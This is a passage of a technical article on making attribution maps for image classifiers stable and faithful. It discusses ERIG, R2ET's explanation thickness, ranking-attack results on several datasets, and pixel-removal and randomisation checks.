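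Expected frequency is also a crude proxy for the gap. Moving every pixel marked as important from the dog to the wall behind it would leave the frequency unchanged, and so would rotating the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it means a map can have an estimated gap of zero and still highlight the wrong object. The measure is useful for detecting methods that blur a map heavily. It doesn't test whether the map changes when the image does, or whether the pixels marked as important affect the prediction.

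### A steady map that is almost uniform

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* is a recent attempt to get stability from the explanation method alone. Like Integrated Gradients, the method (ERIG for short) moves in small steps from a baseline to the image. At each step it divides the change in the network's score among the pixels. With gᵢ as the derivative for pixel i, the pixel's share is

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

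The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. At τ = 3, compared with a pixel whose derivative is zero, a pixel with a derivative of 3 gets 20 times as much, while one with a derivative of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more. As τ grows, the shares become more equal and the map approaches a constant.

Varying the temperature had the same effect as varying SmoothGrad's radius. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that fidelity peaked at an intermediate temperature (τ around 3) and fell at higher temperatures, as the shares became more equal. But stability improved sharply above that temperature and stayed high. Someone choosing τ by stability alone could therefore keep raising it until the map was useless.

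The next table gives some of the results for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of importance. The deletion score measures how quickly confidence falls as pixels are removed in the same order. Relative input stability divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image. IDGI is an earlier method that divides each step in proportion to the squared derivatives.

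| Score | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.388 | 0.514 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.010 | 0.00009 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 30.3 | 102.3 | 18.7 | 1.1 |

ERIG was about as faithful as IDGI and far more stable, but the stability scores overstate its stability. Its max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, while its relative score is only about 28 times lower. The difference implies that the norm of ERIG's maps is roughly 280 times smaller. A set of positive importance values with a fixed total has the smallest norm when all the values are equal, so these maps are probably close to uniform. The large constant part of each map would then make even the relative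 change look small.

The insertion and deletion scores don't detect this because they depend only on the order of the pixels, and tiny differences between nearly equal values can still put the pixels in a sensible order. Software that rescales the map for display magnifies those differences, but none of the three stability scores in the main tests measures how stable those differences are. Pearson correlation would be a better test because it ignores the constant part of the map.

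SmoothGrad's maps were more stable than those of Integrated Gradients but less faithful by the measures used. On all six networks in the main tests, SmoothGrad had lower max-sensitivity and worse insertion and deletion scores. Smoothing may not be the whole cause, since Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel values and basic SmoothGrad doesn't.

### Keeping the most important pixels on top

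People tend to look only at the brightest pixels in a map. Chen and colleagues argue that low curvature alone won't keep those pixels ranked highest, and they measure how stable the ranking is with "explanation thickness". For two pixels i and j, they take the straight line from the original image to a perturbed one, find the fraction of it along which i stays at least as important as j, and average that fraction over many perturbed images. A thickness of 1 means the two pixels never swap order.

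The two-unit network shows why curvature alone can't guarantee this. The table follows the line from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.1). In the last two rows, the first unit has three times the weight of the second.

| Network | Map at the start | Map at the end | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, equal weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Softplus with β = 1, equal weights | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.5 |
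| ReLU, weights 3 and 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Softplus with β = 1, weights 3 and 1 | (1.575, 0.475) | (1.425, 0.525) | 1 |

With equal weights, the Softplus network's map barely changes direction, but the pixels still swap ranks halfway along the line. In the ReLU network, they swap even when the gap between their importance values is wider. Only the network with both a wide gap and low curvature keeps the order.

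A Hessian penalty does nothing to widen a gap that was small at the start, so Chen and colleagues train with one term for the gaps and another for the Hessian:

L = ℓ − λ₁ Σ (Φᵢ − Φⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖,

where Φ is the map and the sum runs over all pairs with pixel i among the top k and pixel j outside it. They call the method R2ET. A faster version compares only pairs close to the border between the two groups, such as the pixels ranked k − 1 and k + 1. R2ET doesn't need to search for perturbed images during training, which makes it cheaper than adversarial training on the maps.

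The gap term replaces the original definition of thickness because a count of swaps has no useful derivative. Unlike the count, the gap term depends on the scale of the derivatives. Doubling every derivative doubles the gaps without changing the order of the pixels, so training can lower this term by making the network steeper. The Hessian term discourages that because it would double too.

Under the ranking attack, R2ET's advantage over a Hessian penalty was only half a percentage point on MNIST, where the network compared pairs of digits, and about one point on CIFAR-10. Results varied much more on other data. The table shows the overlap of the top 8 features for bank and criminal-justice records (COMPAS), and of the top 50 for two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP).

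| Training | Bank | COMPAS | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 83.0% | 84.2% | 45.5% | 69.4% |
| Softplus | 95.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 68.7% |
| Hessian penalty | 78.4% | 82.6% | 58.2% | 75.0% |
| R2ET, gap term only | 100.0% | 91.0% | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| R2ET, both terms | 80.4% | 92.0% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

Each of four training methods came first on one dataset. On the bank records, adding the Hessian term to R2ET lowered the maps' stability by almost 20 points, leaving them less stable than with no constraint. The Hessian penalty came first on BP, but its AUC, a measure of prediction quality, was about four points lower than that of the faster version of R2ET. Chen and colleagues attribute the mixed results to thickness, which R2ET can raise only indirectly. On COMPAS, the number of attack steps needed for the first swap was much more closely related to a record's thickness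 than to its Hessian norm.

Low curvature partly protects the ranking of pixels, because only pixels with nearly equal importance can swap places. In the equal-weight Softplus network, a swap between 0.525 and 0.475 matters little to the user, but it would reduce top-1 overlap from 100% to 0%. Top-k overlap should therefore be reported with a score such as Pearson correlation, which gives little weight to near-ties.

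Widening the gaps also puts faithfulness at risk, because it rewards the network for depending heavily on a few pixels even when the task doesn't require it. If a tumour's texture matters over a wide area, a network that spreads importance evenly may classify better, but its top 50 pixels will be unstable.

### Checking the maps after training

Stability against changes to the image gives no protection if someone alters the network itself, for instance by retraining it to make the same predictions with misleading maps. Even without tampering, a constraint can produce steady maps that no longer identify the pixels the network uses. A pixel-removal test can detect this:

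1. Choose held-out images that the ordinary and constrained networks both classify correctly, and calculate each network's maps.
2. Remove the most important parts of each image in steps of, say, 5% of its area, and record the probability of the original class after each step.
3. Repeat the test on the same images, removing parts at random.
4. Repeat both tests with a different replacement, such as a blurred copy of the image instead of black.

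Removing small squares is better than removing scattered pixels. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing a single pixel removes little information because its neighbours look much the same. They used squares up to 15 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 30 pixels wide on ImageNet.

The random removals are essential because a constrained network may simply be more or less sensitive to missing areas. The following invented numbers show a good and a bad result.

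| Probability of the original class | Ordinary network | Constrained network, good result | Constrained network, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20% removed at random | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Most important 20% removed | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

In the last column, removing the areas that the map marks as important does hardly any more damage than removing random ones. Such a map shouldn't be used to explain the prediction, no matter how stable it is. A milder warning sign is a difference between the last two rows that shrinks steadily as the constraint gets stronger.

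A poor result may be due to the network rather than the map, because the network may draw on evidence from the whole image, so that no 20% of it matters much. Fitting a map directly to the removal results, as Yeh and colleagues did, shows how well any map could do. On CIFAR-10, their fitted map had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 15.99 for Gradient×Input, so the ordinary network's poor score was mostly due to the Gradient×Input map. If the fitted map also does badly, no single set of importance values describes the network well at that image.

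The replacement can distort the test too. Black squares create edges that the network never saw in training, and those edges may lower its confidence. If the object is already black, blackening it changes nothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues criticise removal scores for depending on such choices and the order of removal. One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the pixels removed, but this takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network may rely on different evidence. A conclusion that holds for both black and blurred replacements is more trustworthy than one based on either alone.

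A test that needs less computation is to randomise the network's final layer, so that it can no longer classify, and calculate the maps again. The maps should change a great deal. When Yeh and colleagues did this to a ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the old and new Gradient maps was 0.17 with signed values but 0.57 with absolute values. For SmoothGrad maps, the correlation with absolute values was 0.62. Maps of absolute values, which many of the stability tests use, can therefore look much the same even when the network can no longer tell classes apart.
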